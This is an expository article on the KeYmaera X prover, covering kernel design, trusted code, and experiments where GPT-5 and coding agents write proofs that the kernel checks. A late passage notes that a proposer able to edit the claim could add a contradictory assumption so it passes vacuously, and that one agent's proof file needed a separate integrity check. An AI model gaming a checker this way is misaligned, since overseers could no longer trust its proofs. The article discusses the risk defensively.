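The ratio in the last column makes the person's share look smaller than it is, because KeYmaera X builds proofs from very small steps. Mitsch and colleagues noted in 2020 that a single rule of the older KeYmaera can correspond to thousands of axiom applications in the new prover. Conceptual steps are a fairer comparison. The person wrote one line for every six conceptual steps of the static safety theorem, which states that the robot never hits a stationary obstacle, and one for every two of the liveness theorem, which states that the robot can get through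 an intersection. The line count also doesn't measure how long the person thought, since a one-line invariant could take a minute or a month to find.

ARCH-COMP, the yearly prover comparison, measures the split differently. These are the numbers of problems that KeYmaera X proved in the last two years with full scripts, with hints only, and with no help at all:

| Category | Problems | 2025: scripts | 2025: hints | 2025: automatic | 2026: scripts | 2026: hints | 2026: automatic |
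|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small hybrid systems | 61 | 60 | 52 | 50 | 60 | 49 | 50 |
| Nonlinear differential equations | 141 | 107 | 96 | 59 | 101 | 56 | 85 |
| Games against an opponent | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Case studies | 8 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 213 | 178 | 156 | 116 | 172 | 112 | 142 |

In 2025, hints raised the total from 116 to 156, and scripts raised it to 178. Hints, which supply only formulas, therefore accounted for nearly two thirds of the improvement. Almost all of the gain from hints was on nonlinear differential equations, where the main difficulty is finding the invariant. On the small hybrid systems, hints added only two problems and scripts added another eight.

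In 2026 KeYmaera X proved 30 fewer problems with hints than without, because it no longer switches to full automation when a user's tactic fails. How much a hint helps therefore depends partly on what the software does when the hint is not enough. Correct hints can also slow a proof down, and in 2020 the automatic search found some proofs faster without them.

The score for scripts on nonlinear problems fell too, from 107 to 101. Mitsch and colleagues explain the drop for hints but not this one. They had moved the prover to a new version of its programming language that year, which may have broken some scripts.

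Over a longer period, automatic search has taken over work that used to need scripts. By 2020 it proved about as many of the small hybrid systems as scripts had the year before. Progress on the case studies has been slower. The 2020 report named real arithmetic as the main obstacle, and in 2026 the three case studies that still needed scripts were again the ones with harder arithmetic. Once written, the scripts are quick to check, and the eight case studies take 9.2 seconds on average and 31.2 at most. But each script works for only one problem. Mitsch and colleagues want to turn the scripts into general proof automation and propose using language models to do it, as Kabra and colleagues have begun to do.

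## How a small kernel makes wrong proof steps harmless

KeYmaera X comes with about 400 tactics, and its users write more. Some certainly contain mistakes. A tactic may lose an assumption, pick the wrong axiom or substitute the wrong formula into the right axiom. These mistakes do not make a proof unsound, because tactics can carry out proof steps only through the kernel, which allows only sound ones.

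### Theorems as a protected data type

This design goes back to Edinburgh LCF, a prover that Robin Milner and colleagues built in the 1970s. They developed it alongside a new programming language, ML, in which every value has a type, such as number or text. One type was "theorem", and only the logic's axioms and inference rules could create values of that type. Users could write any program to search for proofs, but the compiler rejected programs that tried to create a theorem in any other way.

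KeYmaera X does the same in the programming language Scala. Fulton and colleagues call its protected type a proof certificate. A certificate consists of a conclusion and a list of open goals, and guarantees that the conclusion is valid if all the goals are. Tactics and the user interface can read certificates, but only the kernel can create them.

A proof of the escalator claim starts with a certificate whose conclusion and only open goal are both the claim itself. This certificate is correct because every claim follows from itself, and each kernel step preserves that correctness. If a tactic supplies the bad invariant x≥2, the kernel still applies the loop rule and returns a certificate with three open goals, one of which is false. That certificate guarantees the claim only if all three goals hold. The proof cannot be completed from there, because sound steps cannot prove a false goal.

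### Uniform substitution

All this depends on the kernel being correct, so it helps if people can read all of it. Proof rules for hybrid systems tend to make that difficult. For example, replacing a differential equation with its solution is sound only if the proposed solution solves the equation, has the right starting value and uses a new variable for time. A rule with such side conditions is in effect an algorithm for accepting or rejecting formulas, so a prover with many such rules has many places where a check can be wrong.

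In *A Complete Uniform Substitution Calculus for Differential Dynamic Logic* (2016), Platzer moved the checks into one place. The axioms are a finite list of ordinary dL formulas, which the programmer can copy into the kernel as text. One rule, uniform substitution, adapts them to the current goal. Under this rule, which Alonzo Church introduced for first-order logic, consistently replacing symbols in a proved formula gives another proved formula, provided the replacement passes a test.

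The axiom for choices contains the symbols a and b, which stand for arbitrary programs, and P, which stands for an arbitrary formula. The escalator proof uses it like this:

```
axiom:         [a ∪ b]P  ↔  [a]P ∧ [b]P

replace:       a  by  ?x>1; x:=x−1
               b  by  x'=v
               P  by  x>0

result:        [(?x>1; x:=x−1) ∪ x'=v] x>0
                  ↔  [?x>1; x:=x−1] x>0  ∧  [x'=v] x>0
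```

The symbol ↔ means that both sides are true in exactly the same states. A tactic outside the kernel finds the replacements by comparing the axiom with the goal. If the tactic gets them wrong, either the kernel rejects them or the result is a true formula that does not fit the goal.

The axiom for assignments shows why the kernel sometimes has to refuse:

```
[x:=f] p(x)  ↔  p(f)
```

Here f stands for a value and p for a property. The axiom means that p holds for x after the assignment exactly when it holds for f beforehand. For the step down the escalator, f becomes x−1 and p becomes "is greater than 0". This gives the correct equivalence [x:=x−1] x>0 ↔ x−1>0.

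Now suppose a careless tactic replaces p not by the property "is greater than 0" but by the fixed formula x>0, which ignores p's argument. The result would be

```
[x:=x−1] x>0  ↔  x>0
```

This is false for x=0.5. On the left, x is the height after the step, while on the right it is the height before. With this formula, a tactic could prove the safety of the faulty escalator from the first section, where the test is ?x>0. The goal for stepping down would reduce to x>0 ⊢ x>0, and the prover would certify the system as safe even though a person can end up at −0.5.

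The kernel refuses the replacement because it would put the variable x where the program has just changed x. Bohrer, Rahli and colleagues give a shorter example of such a clash in *Formally Verified Differential Dynamic Logic*. Replacing f by 1 and p by the formula x=1 would give [x:=1] x=1 ↔ x=1. The left side is always true, but the right side is true only if x was already 1.

The kernel applies the same test to another axiom, p → [a]p, which means that if a fact p is true before a program a runs, it is still true afterward. The kernel lets a tactic replace p with v≥0 and a with the body of the escalator loop, because nothing in the loop changes v. It rejects x≥2 as a replacement for p, because the loop changes x.

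To apply the test, the kernel has to compute from a program's text which variables the program reads and which it changes. This takes some care, because the old value of a variable can matter even when the program assigns to it. *A Uniform Substitution Calculus for Differential Dynamic Logic* (Platzer, 2015) gives the example [x:=1 ∪ y:=2] x≥1. The first branch sets x to 1, but the second leaves x unchanged, so the formula is false if x starts below 1.

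The kernel grew from about 1,700 lines of code and 49 axioms in 2015 to about 2,000 lines and 54 axioms by 2020. Besides uniform substitution, it contains a rule for renaming variables and the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "implies", which are not strictly needed but make proofs faster.

### When every rule is part of the trusted base

In the original KeYmaera, proof rules were small trusted programs called taclets. They were convenient because the prover automatically applied them in more general situations than their authors had written down. For instance, if a taclet split a choice into two goals, the prover kept all other assumptions in both, which is sound.

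For loops it is not. Consider a person who starts at height 2 and may step down any number of times, with no test and no upward ride:

```
x=2  →  [(x:=x−1)∗] x≥1
```

The claim is false, since two steps lead to height 0. With x≥1 as the invariant, and with the assumption x=2 kept in every goal, the loop rule would produce these goals:

```
x=2         ⊢  x≥1
x=2, x≥1    ⊢  x≥1
x=2, x≥1    ⊢  [x:=x−1] x≥1
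```

All three are true. The mistake is in the third, which should cover every pass through the loop but covers only the first because x=2 is still among the assumptions.

The developers had to write KeYmaera's loop taclet so that leftover assumptions did no harm. According to Mitsch and Platzer, it relied on a helper function with 788 complicated lines of Java, and the taclet for differential invariants relied on another 2,413 lines of Java and Scala. All of this belonged to the trusted base, as did any rule a user added. Fulton and colleagues note that such rules are hard to get right. Every attempt to give KeYmaera a tactic language made the tactics part of the trusted base too. Only three people managed to add their own proof automation.

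Mitsch and Platzer's line counts for the three provers show how much code a user had to trust:

| Prover | Core | Core with parser, display and solver connections | Whole prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| KeYmaera | 105,000 | 136,000 | 182,000 |
| KeYmaeraD | 4,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 |
| KeYmaera X | 2,000 | 7,000 | 64,000 |

KeYmaeraD is also small, but its size was not enough to rule out wrong proofs, because users could create new proof rules anywhere in the code. They could also write the solution of a differential equation into the input file, and KeYmaeraD would use it without checking. KeYmaera X has a larger code base, but errors in about nine tenths of it cannot make it accept a wrong proof.

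### Tactics that guess

Because the kernel checks every step, a tactic can try a step without knowing whether it is sound. For example, KeYmaera X's tactic for assignments routinely starts by trying to replace the variable with its assigned value, which gives the simplest result and is usually correct.

One exception is an assignment z:=y followed by the differential equation y'=z. The assignment copies the value of y into z, and z then stays constant while y changes. If y starts at 1, it grows at the constant rate 1 and reaches 3 after two units of time. Replacing z with y would turn the equation into y'=y, and y would grow exponentially to about 7.4 in the same time. The kernel rejects this substitution. The tactic then falls back on a clumsier method, which always works and records z=y as an assumption about the starting values.

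An earlier version of the tactic tried to predict which method would be sound. Mitsch and Platzer report that this was too error-prone unless the tactic copied the kernel's own test exactly. It was simpler to have the tactic attempt a method and the kernel accept or reject the result.

Pegasus, which searches for invariants, includes numerical methods that may return wrong answers, for example because of rounding. This is acceptable because KeYmaera X still has to prove every invariant that Pegasus suggests. Solving differential equations has also moved out of the trusted base. The original KeYmaera trusted outside software to return correct solutions, whereas KeYmaera X uses about 1,500 lines of tactics to prove each solution from the axioms. Fulton and colleagues call the strategies that this freedom permits "courageous".

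Bugs in tactics still matter, but they show up as missing proofs. An early version of the loop tactic lost the assumption b>0 in a problem where each pass through the loop added 1/b to x. Without that assumption, the true claim that x doesn't shrink became unprovable. Developers notice such a bug when a proof that used to work fails, but, as Mitsch and Platzer point out, nobody notices when a prover suddenly accepts something it should not.

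### Why the proposer can be unreliable

One might object that interactive provers are designed to let people supply the ideas that a reliable search lacks, whereas a language model produces plenty of ideas, many of them wrong. It may propose an invariant that isn't one, apply a rule where it does not fit, or invent a tactic that does not exist.

This objection is weak by itself, because KeYmaera X already takes proposals from buggy tactics, inexact numerical methods and undergraduates learning logic. As with those sources, when a language model makes a bad proposal, either the kernel rejects the step or the proof is left with an open goal that nobody can close.

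A sound kernel never accepts a wrong proof, no matter how many an AI submits. If a reviewer catches 99 percent of wrong proofs and makes independent errors, the chance of accepting at least one of 100 wrong proofs is 1−0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. With a sound kernel, a proposer that is right once in a thousand tries can therefore be useful, as long as the tries are quick. But a bad suggestion can make quantifier elimination run for hours.

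Wrong proof steps are harmless only if the kernel is sound and the formal statement stays fixed. Soundness matters because a persistent search may find a flaw that no human user would have run into, and people have found flaws even in the kernel of Lean, a widely used interactive prover. The statement must stay fixed because a proposer that can edit the escalator claim can add the assumption v<0 to the existing v≥0. No escalator satisfies both, so the claim becomes vacuously true, and the kernel correctly accepts the proof.

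### Errors in the kernel itself

A kernel of 1,700 lines can still contain mistakes. In 2017 Bohrer and colleagues checked the theory behind it with two other interactive provers, Isabelle and Coq. They defined hybrid programs and their meaning in each prover, then proved that the axioms are valid and that uniform substitution and renaming are sound.

The work exposed a bug in KeYmaera X's rule for renaming an assigned variable. In dL, the rate of change x' is a variable in its own right, which a program can read. The following formula is therefore valid:

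```
[x:=x'] x=x'
```

The rule was supposed to rename x to y in the assignment and in the claim after it, but not on the right side of the assignment. Because x' belongs to x, the x' in the claim became y':

```
[y:=x'] y=y'
```

This is false whenever x' and y' differ. The kernel should have rejected the renaming because the claim mentions x', but it did not check for that. A tactic could have exploited the bug to prove a falsehood. The developers fixed it by adding the missing condition, and no existing part of KeYmaera X had depended on the error. Bohrer and colleagues found a bug only in renaming, which was also the only part of the kernel that nobody had justified with a proof on paper.

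Their Isabelle and Coq proofs cover the logic, not the Scala code. Each version includes a small proof checker that runs inside Isabelle or Coq, which they tried on a few examples, but they left a standalone verified kernel for later. The Coq version proved only one direction of the differential ghost axiom, because the available library lacked a theorem about the existence of solutions to differential equations. Neither version could do real arithmetic, so users had to leave arithmetic facts open or add them as axioms.

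Verifying the kernel also adds code that has to be trusted. Isabelle's core has 8,913 lines and Coq's kernel has 16,538, both several times larger than the kernel they helped to check. Someone also has to check that hybrid programs are defined to mean what was intended. Bohrer and colleagues say they cannot tell whether a tiny unverified kernel or a verified one inside a larger prover is more likely to be correct. They argue for having both, because a mistake would then have to go unnoticed in several independent systems.

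To verify an everyday proof, a second checker needs a record of its steps, but KeYmaera X normally keeps none to save time. Bohrer's project page, *KeYmaera X Verification*, describes a later proof-export feature and a verified checker for the exported proofs. The team has used both on safety proofs of actual systems. A wrong step in an exported proof would have to get past both the Scala kernel and the verified checker.

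Like any program, the kernel also depends on the software that runs it. Fulton and colleagues mention Scala's pattern matching, which the kernel uses to recognise the form of a formula, and compare this dependence to Isabelle's dependence on its own programming language.

### Reading and displaying formulas

People read and write formulas as text, which a parser converts into the data structures the kernel works on. If the parser parses the input file incorrectly, the kernel may correctly prove a claim that nobody intended. The text `a ∪ b; c`, for example, could mean "either run a, or run b and then c" or "run either a or b, and then run c". If b is "accelerate" and c is "check the distance", only the second reading includes a check after a.

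KeYmaera X guards against parsing errors by printing each formula, parsing the printed text, and checking that it gets the same formula back. The printed version counts as proved, not the text in the input file, so a user can compare the two. The check catches disagreements between the parser and the printer, but it would miss a mistake they share, such as a wrong convention about where the brackets go. The user would have to notice a mistake like that.

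### Arithmetic from outside

Real arithmetic is the biggest exception to the kernel's control. When only inequalities are left, KeYmaera X sends them to Mathematica or Z3, two large programs that its developers did not write, and accepts the answer. If one of them wrongly confirmed that x>0 implies x−1>0, KeYmaera X would prove the faulty escalator safe, even if the kernel had no bugs.

The design limits this risk somewhat. The solvers decide only the final arithmetic goals, and KeYmaera X stores each answer as a separate lemma, so a user can check the same lemmas with a different solver.

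Asking the solver for evidence would be safer. To show that x²+y² is never less than 2xy, a solver can supply the square (x−y)². The prover multiplies it out, gets x²+y²−2xy, and concludes that this difference is never negative, because a square never is. Checking the square is easy even though finding it may be hard, so the solver becomes one more proposer that the prover doesn't have to trust. In theory such evidence exists for every true formula of the form "for all real numbers …", but according to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, the method works in practice only for problems of medium complexity.

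Other researchers have tried to verify the solver itself. *Verified Quadratic Virtual Substitution for Real Arithmetic* (2021) does this in about 23,000 lines of Isabelle for a method that handles variables with powers up to 2. To decide whether some x satisfies x²−5x+6<0, the method uses the roots 2 and 3 to pick only a few test points, including one just above 2, where the inequality holds. The verified program solved 304 benchmark problems, compared with 191 for the unverified solver SMT-RAT and 322 for the same method in the Wolfram Engine, which is closely related to Mathematica.

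*A Verified Decision Procedure for Univariate Real Arithmetic with the BKR Algorithm* (2021) provides another verified method, for formulas with a single variable raised to any power. At that time, nobody had fully verified cylindrical algebraic decomposition, the standard general algorithm for several variables. *A First Complete Algorithm for Real Quantifier Elimination in Isabelle/HOL* (2022) provided a verified procedure for all formulas of real arithmetic, using a different algorithm.

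A complete procedure can be too slow in practice, and KeYmaera X's documentation still recommends Mathematica or the Wolfram Engine for more functionality than Z3 offers. The proofs closest to engineering practice have the hardest arithmetic, so they probably depend most on unverified solvers.

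## Language models choosing the tactics in KeYmaera X

A sound kernel makes it safe for a language model to write tactic scripts, but the scripts may still be useless. In March 2026 Kabra and colleagues published the first direct test. They designed five problems that KeYmaera X could not prove automatically, and had GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, write the scripts in place of a person. GPT-5 found proofs for all five.

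### How the loop works

GPT-5 first writes an analysis of the problem, which covers who controls which decision and how the system behaves in different situations. Then three steps repeat:

1. GPT-5 writes a complete tactic script.
2. KeYmaera X runs the script. If no open goals remain, the proof is finished.
3. Otherwise GPT-5 condenses the outcome into a summary, which becomes part of the prompt for the next script.

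The system model and the claim stay fixed, so the loop can end only when the original claim is proved or the budget runs out.

KeYmaera X runs each script from the beginning, and GPT-5 receives only the text output. Kabra and colleagues therefore instruct GPT-5 to keep the steps that work, add one or two at a time, and insert `print` commands that display the open goals. The script grows much as it does when a person clicks through a proof.

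They print one failed attempt in full. It comes from a problem in which substances A and B react and heat up a reactor, whose temperature must never exceed Tmax. GPT-5 proposed a suitable invariant straight away. For the case where A runs out first, its main part is

```
kA·Temp + kT·A  ≤  kA·Tmax
```

where kA and kT are constants. While the reaction runs, kT·A falls exactly as fast as kA·Temp rises, so the left side never changes. Since A cannot be negative, the temperature stays at or below Tmax.

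GPT-5 had the right idea, but its script still failed because its steps were in the wrong order for the goals. The guide in GPT-5's prompt lists the three goals of the loop rule in the order start, loop body, claim. In this run KeYmaera X returned the claim second and the loop body third, so the steps GPT-5 had written for the claim ran on the loop body, where they didn't fit. The order evidently varies, because the finished predator-prey script has the loop body second. The prover's output ran to dozens of lines, most of which repeated the script and the goals.

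A summary reduces such output to what matters for the next attempt. Its fixed parts are the overall plan, the latest script, the open goals, past mistakes and how to avoid them, and failed approaches with any counterexamples. When Kabra and colleagues instead gave GPT-5 the full list of earlier scripts and outputs, it solved only two of the five problems.

### Five problems and what they cost

Kabra and colleagues state the problems as hybrid games, in an extension of dL called differential game logic. The two players are Angel, who makes the choices that the engineer controls, and Demon, who makes all the others, such as how long a differential equation runs. In this logic, the formula ⟨α⟩φ means that Angel can ensure φ holds at the end, whatever Demon does. A proof may therefore have to supply Angel's choices as well as invariants.

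In the predator-prey problem, a forest department must keep two animal populations above their minimums by occasionally releasing more animals. In the train problem, a train must stop before the end of its permitted track. It has an ordinary brake and an air brake that takes effect gradually, and its resistance depends on the square of its speed. In the chemical reactor problem, the reactor must stay cool enough no matter how often its controller switches the reaction on and off.

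In the coolant problem, a nuclear plant's cooling system has to absorb enough heat by a deadline without using too much coolant. In the last problem, Angel chooses the starting positions and speeds of two coupled Van der Pol oscillators, and the sum of their positions must never exceed a given bound.

Each problem got two sets of four parallel runs. A set stopped when one of its runs found a proof or when its calls to GPT-5 had cost 12 dollars in total.

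| Problem | First set | Second set | Solved without summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey | $12.0, 93 min, no proof | $3.6, 28 min | no |
| Train | $7.0, 44 min | $5.2, 31 min | no |
| Chemical reaction | $2.0, 17 min | $3.7, 32 min | yes |
| Coolant | $6.9, 47 min | $5.8, 40 min | no |
| Oscillators | $3.3, 27 min | $5.5, 41 min | yes |

Nine of the ten sets produced a proof, so the successes were not just single lucky runs. Kabra and colleagues mention, as an anecdote, that the coolant proof once took a human expert three days. Both sets completed it in under an hour.

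The automatic mode's score of 0 out of 5 is weak evidence, because Kabra and colleagues designed the problems to be too hard for it to solve. The comparison with and without summaries is more informative, but it depends on three problems. Even if summaries made no difference, the results on all three would favour them by chance one time in eight.

Summaries also add overhead, because each attempt then takes two calls to GPT-5 instead of one. The chemical reaction took 80 calls with summaries and 52 without, but GPT-5 probably tried about as many scripts either way.

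### The predator-prey proof

The predator-prey problem was the most expensive, and Kabra and colleagues print the whole proof script. Let x be the number of prey and y the number of predators. Leaving out the formal notation, the game is:

```
repeat as often as Demon likes:
    Angel releases xadd ≥ 0 prey and yadd ≥ 0 predators
    x' = x·(a − b·y),   y' = y·(d·x − g)     for as long as Demon likes

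Angel wins if x ≥ xmin and y ≥ ymin at the end
```

Prey multiply at the rate a and predators die at the rate g, while b and d set how encounters between them change each population. Left alone, the populations usually rise and fall in cycles, and Demon can stop at the lowest point of a cycle. Neither population changes at the one balance point, x=g/d and y=a/b. For example, if a=4, b=2, d=1 and g=3, and populations are measured in thousands, the balance point is 3,000 prey and 2,000 predators.

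Angel can win by releasing just enough animals to reach the balance point, then adding none in later rounds. This works if both populations start at or below the balance point and the balance point is at or above both minimums, which the problem assumes. The proof doesn't cover a department that misses the balance point by a few animals.

GPT-5's script has 49 lines. A shortened version, with labels for the steps that need an idea, looks like this:

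```
unfold                                        routine
loop("x>=xmin & y>=ymin & x<=g/d & ...")      IDEA: the invariant
  auto                                        routine: it holds at the start
  existsR("g/d - x");  QE                     IDEA: how many prey to add
  existsR("a/b - y");  QE                     IDEA: how many predators to add
  boxAnd; andR                                routine: split the invariant
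  dC("x=g/d & y=a/b")                         IDEA: the populations stay put
    dW; QE                                    routine: so the invariant holds
    dC("d*x-g=0 & a-b*y=0")                   IDEA: the same fact as polynomials
      dW; QE                                  routine
      dRI; QE                                 IDEA: the right rule
  auto                                        routine: the invariant is enough
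```

The two `existsR` steps supply Angel's choices. The goal is to prove that a suitable number of animals exists, and the script specifies that number. The invariant includes x≤g/d, so g/d−x is never negative, as the game requires.

The last idea is the least obvious. To show that the prey stay at the balance point, the script has to prove that h=d·x−g remains 0. The usual rule, `dI`, looks at the rate of change of h:

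```
h'  =  d·x·(a − b·y)
```

This is 0 at the balance point but not in general, and `dI` does not allow the proof to assume that the populations are at the balance point while they change. The rarer rule `dRI` checks the starting state instead. There, h and h' are both 0. The next rate of change is

```
h''  =  (a − b·y)·h'  −  b·d·x·y·h
```

so it is 0 too, and the same argument applies to every further rate. A quantity that starts at 0 with all its rates of change at 0 stays at 0, provided the equations are polynomial.

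The guide in the prompt explains several rules for differential equations, but not `dRI`. GPT-5 probably knew it from its training data.

An expert would have written a shorter script than GPT-5, which splits the invariant first and then proves twice, in almost identical words, that the populations stay constant. A comment labels the second half as the proof of y≥ymin, although the loop rule requires it to cover all the remaining parts of the invariant. The kernel ignores comments, so the proof is unaffected, but the label could mislead a reader.

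An invariant must follow from the starting conditions, and here people had already written starting conditions strong enough to serve as the invariant, so GPT-5 needed less insight to find it. For the chemical reaction, GPT-5 likewise copied the decisive formula from the assumptions. The coolant system's starting condition is a long formula that distinguishes several cases, and the paper's figure labels it as the invariant. GPT-5 still had to recognise that these conditions remain true after each pass through the loop, and then prove it.

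GPT-5 had no such help with the oscillators, but they have an easy solution. If both start at rest at position 0, they never move. Kabra and colleagues do not report whether GPT-5 chose this solution.

### Guessing the control conditions

In a second experiment, Kabra and colleagues removed the helpful starting conditions and asked for a control envelope, which describes all the choices a controller may make without risking safety. An engineer can build any controller that stays within the envelope, or use the envelope in a runtime monitor.

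People used to find such conditions themselves. The slides for *CESAR* describe the usual method as repeatedly conjecturing conditions and trying to prove them. In 2024, *CESAR* automated part of this work by filling in the control conditions after a person provided the shape of the system model. A later version for games solved none of the five problems, though Kabra and colleagues note that it might have solved them with heuristics made for each case.

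Their new method works backwards from the end of the game. For each part, it computes a condition under which Angel can still win from there. Simple assignments need only substitution. For loops, differential equations and free choices, GPT-5 guesses the condition, and Z3 or KeYmaera X checks the guess. In the predator-prey game, one of the conditions is

```
d·(x + xadd) = g   and   xadd ≥ 0
```

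which leaves Angel exactly one permitted number of prey to add, the one that leads to the balance point.

A failed check can mean that the guess is wrong or that it is right but too hard to prove automatically. GPT-5 then decides whether to attempt a detailed proof, using the loop from the first experiment, or to revise an earlier guess. With at most four runs and 10 dollars per problem, this approach solved four of the five. When Kabra and colleagues replaced both options with a fixed scheme of retries, the system solved only the chemical reaction and the oscillators.

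The failure was evidently on the coolant system, where GPT-5 used its whole budget. GPT-5 had proved this system safe twice when people supplied the long starting condition, but it could not find the conditions itself. The comparison is not exact because the synthesis budget was smaller, but it suggests that much of the difficulty was in finding the starting condition.

People also gave GPT-5 a sentence of guidance for each problem. For the predator-prey game, the guidance was to reach the balance point as soon as possible. For the oscillators, it was to keep them in antiphase, so that one moves left whenever the other moves right. Each sentence contained the central idea of the solution, and GPT-5 had to turn that idea into exact formulas that pass the checks.

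### A verified answer to a different request

Kabra and colleagues ran the synthesis without the initial analysis and planning to see what those steps contributed. Three of the five problems still ended with a verified solution, but one of those solutions was not the one specified in the guidance. They don't say which problem it was for.

The prover correctly confirmed that Angel wins if she follows the conditions. It could not compare those conditions with the guidance, because the guidance was an English sentence and not part of the formal statement. In the full method, GPT-5 turns the guidance into a plan, and the prompts for later guesses include that plan. Without the planning step, the guesses were probably less connected to the request.

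In one log from the predator-prey game, for example, GPT-5's analysis swapped the players' roles, so that Angel controlled how long the differential equation runs and Demon released the animals. GPT-5 therefore planned to stop the equation immediately in every round. The populations would then never fall, and x≥xmin and y≥ymin would be a valid invariant. The check rejected this guess because Demon actually controls the duration and can wait until a population drops below its minimum.

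The formal game thus protected against GPT-5's misreading of the rules. But if Angel really had controlled the duration, the guess would have passed, although people wanted the populations at the balance point. (GPT-5's options after the failed check did not include redoing the analysis, so this run could revise its guesses but would keep the mistaken analysis in its prompt.)

A person who writes the request into the claim still has to check that the claim matches what they meant. For the oscillators, antiphase means x1+x2=0, and the prover could check that this always holds. But two oscillators at rest at 0 also satisfy that condition, and a person who wanted them to oscillate would have to notice. A proof can establish something other than what people intended whether or not it involves hybrid systems or language models.

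### What people still supplied

Kabra and colleagues wrote all five system models and the claims about them, but language models can do some of this work too. In *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?* (2025), language models translated descriptions of moving objects into differential game logic and succeeded on 70 percent of 20 problems, counting the best of five attempts. The researchers could check the translations because the problems were physics exercises with known solutions. A new train controller has no known solution to compare a translation with.

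The prompts also contain a lot of human expertise. The tactic guide explains the proof rules, common error messages and how to look for an invariant. For instance, it advises starting from the assumptions and weakening them as needed, while keeping all facts about the signs of constants. Worked examples show how to extend an unfinished script, and one sample analysis covers a version of the skydiver.

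The guide also covers a bug in KeYmaera X that sometimes stops `dW` from working. Adding the fact 1=1 to the proof usually gets around it, and the predator-prey script does this four times. Without this advice, a newcomer to KeYmaera X would probably have lost hours to the bug, and GPT-5 might have spent much of its budget on it.

The guide is reusable, unlike a proof script. Kabra and colleagues used the same prompts for all five problems, so the expert wrote general instructions once instead of working on individual proofs.

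They also set the spending limits, choosing $12 for a set of proof runs because GPT-5's reasoning tended to go wrong beyond that point. A larger budget alone would therefore probably have helped little.

### How far five problems go

Mitsch and Platzer develop KeYmaera X, so the test had unusually knowledgeable designers. They and their colleagues chose the problems, wrote the guide and set the limits, and the paper doesn't report testing the finished method on problems they had set aside. The results show that GPT-5 can do an expert's work on some hard problems, but not how often it would succeed on new problems from engineers.

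The 71 problems that KeYmaera X's automatic mode left unproved in the 2026 prover comparison already provide a larger test set. Mitsch and colleagues did not include the GPT-5 method in that comparison.

GPT-5 is also well behind the best language models of late 2026. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the five problems with a newer model, so it is unclear whether one would still fail on the coolant conditions.

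Related work has mostly focused on a narrower task, finding barrier certificates. A barrier certificate is a kind of invariant, a function whose values separate the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones. In *BarrierBench*, Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2025) had language models propose and refine such functions, which a solver then checked. In some cases the models also designed a matching controller. *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (2026) describes a language model specially trained to write the certificates. This avoids a limitation of many older search methods, which fix the form of the function in advance, for example as a polynomial of a certain degree. *LLM2Cert* (2026) combines proposals from a language model with checks by solvers and the interactive prover Lean.

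The division of labour is the same as in KeYmaera X, but a certificate is a single formula, whereas Kabra and colleagues' method also has to organise a whole proof, with nested loops and choices by two players.

Newer language models may not need such a carefully built loop. For proofs about software, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) got better results by letting a general coding agent choose its own approach, as described in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, and *ProofCoder* (2026) reports gains from continuous reasoning and a more flexible loop. The summaries that were decisive for GPT-5 may therefore be useful mainly for models of its generation, which have trouble with long, repetitive output. Both newer systems still use the prover to determine whether a proof is valid.

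## AI-written proofs about software and protocols

Most of the evidence on AI-written safety proofs comes from ordinary programs and from protocols, the rules by which several computers coordinate. Neither contains differential equations, but proofs about them need invariants for the same reason that proofs about loops do. One can treat a protocol as a loop in which each pass carries out one permitted action, such as sending a message.

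Researchers have tried three ways of dividing the work between a language model and conventional software. The language model can write the whole proof, or it can split the claim into smaller ones for automatic tools to prove. A search program can also direct the proof and use the language model only to supply missing pieces, such as an invariant.

### Writing the whole proof

Bayazıt, Li and Si (2025), in *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification*, tested the simplest arrangement, in which a language model gets one attempt at each proof and no feedback. The theorems came from two projects in Rocq, the interactive prover formerly known as Coq. One, hs-to-coq, proves facts about the standard library of the programming language Haskell, and the other, Verdi, is about distributed systems. The model was given each theorem's statement with relevant definitions and earlier theorems.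 OpenAI's o4-mini proved 51.9 percent of the 187 Haskell theorems, and GPT-4o proved 30.6 percent of the 579 in Verdi. Without the definitions and earlier theorems, o4-mini proved only 27.8 percent of the Haskell theorems and 7.8 percent of those in Verdi.

Long proofs failed more often than short ones. Some of the longer Verdi proofs that succeeded were identical to the published originals, so the language models had probably seen them in training. The oddest failures repeated one tactic over and over. But o4-mini found a four-tactic proof of a theorem whose original proof had 29 tactics. The shorter proof used the preceding theorem in the file, which was the same statement in contrapositive form ("if not B, then not A" instead of "if A, then B").

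A human expert would also do badly at writing proofs without running the prover, so Kan and colleagues let their coding agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.7, retry each lemma up to 30 times. After each failure, the agent received the failed step, the error message and the open goal. The main test was Iris, a Rocq library for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. The agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in the library's four core modules, 79.2 percent of them at the first attempt. The run took about 380 hours without human intervention.

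The original Iris proofs are public, but Kan and colleagues found that the agent's proofs differed from the originals except on trivial lemmas. The agent also proved 72 lemmas for an unfinished Lean version of Iris, and no Lean proofs of these lemmas existed to copy. It proved all 318 theorems in a Rocq library about regular languages, of which earlier language-model provers had proved barely one in eight.

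The agent earned these perfect scores after the library's human developers had chosen the definitions and stated the lemmas in an order that lets each proof use the earlier ones. The scores therefore do not show that the agent could have built Iris. The size of the lemmas also affects the difficulty of the agent's task. The Lean version divides its material into 72 lemmas where the Rocq version has 49, and the agent's first-attempt success rate was 90.3 percent in Lean and 75.5 percent in Rocq.

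The agent could edit the proof file, so Kan and colleagues also had to add a separate check that every lemma was still there, unchanged and proved.

### Splitting the claim

TLA+ is a language for describing protocols and other systems, and its proofs are trees of claims instead of sequences of tactics. For example, suppose that x and y are whole numbers, and the claim is

```
0 < y < x   and   x + y + xy = 80    →    x = 26
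```

One can split this into two easier claims. The first is that the equation implies (x+1)(y+1) = 81. The second is that 27·3 is the only way to write 81 as such a product with 0 < y < x, so x is 26.

*Towards Language Model Guided TLA+ Proof Automation* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2025) uses language models to split claims into smaller ones. The program first tries to prove a claim with automatic provers. If that fails, it prompts a language model for smaller claims, and the TLA+ prover, TLAPS, checks that these together imply the original. The program then repeats the process on each smaller claim. These claims resemble the cuts a person adds to a KeYmaera X proof.

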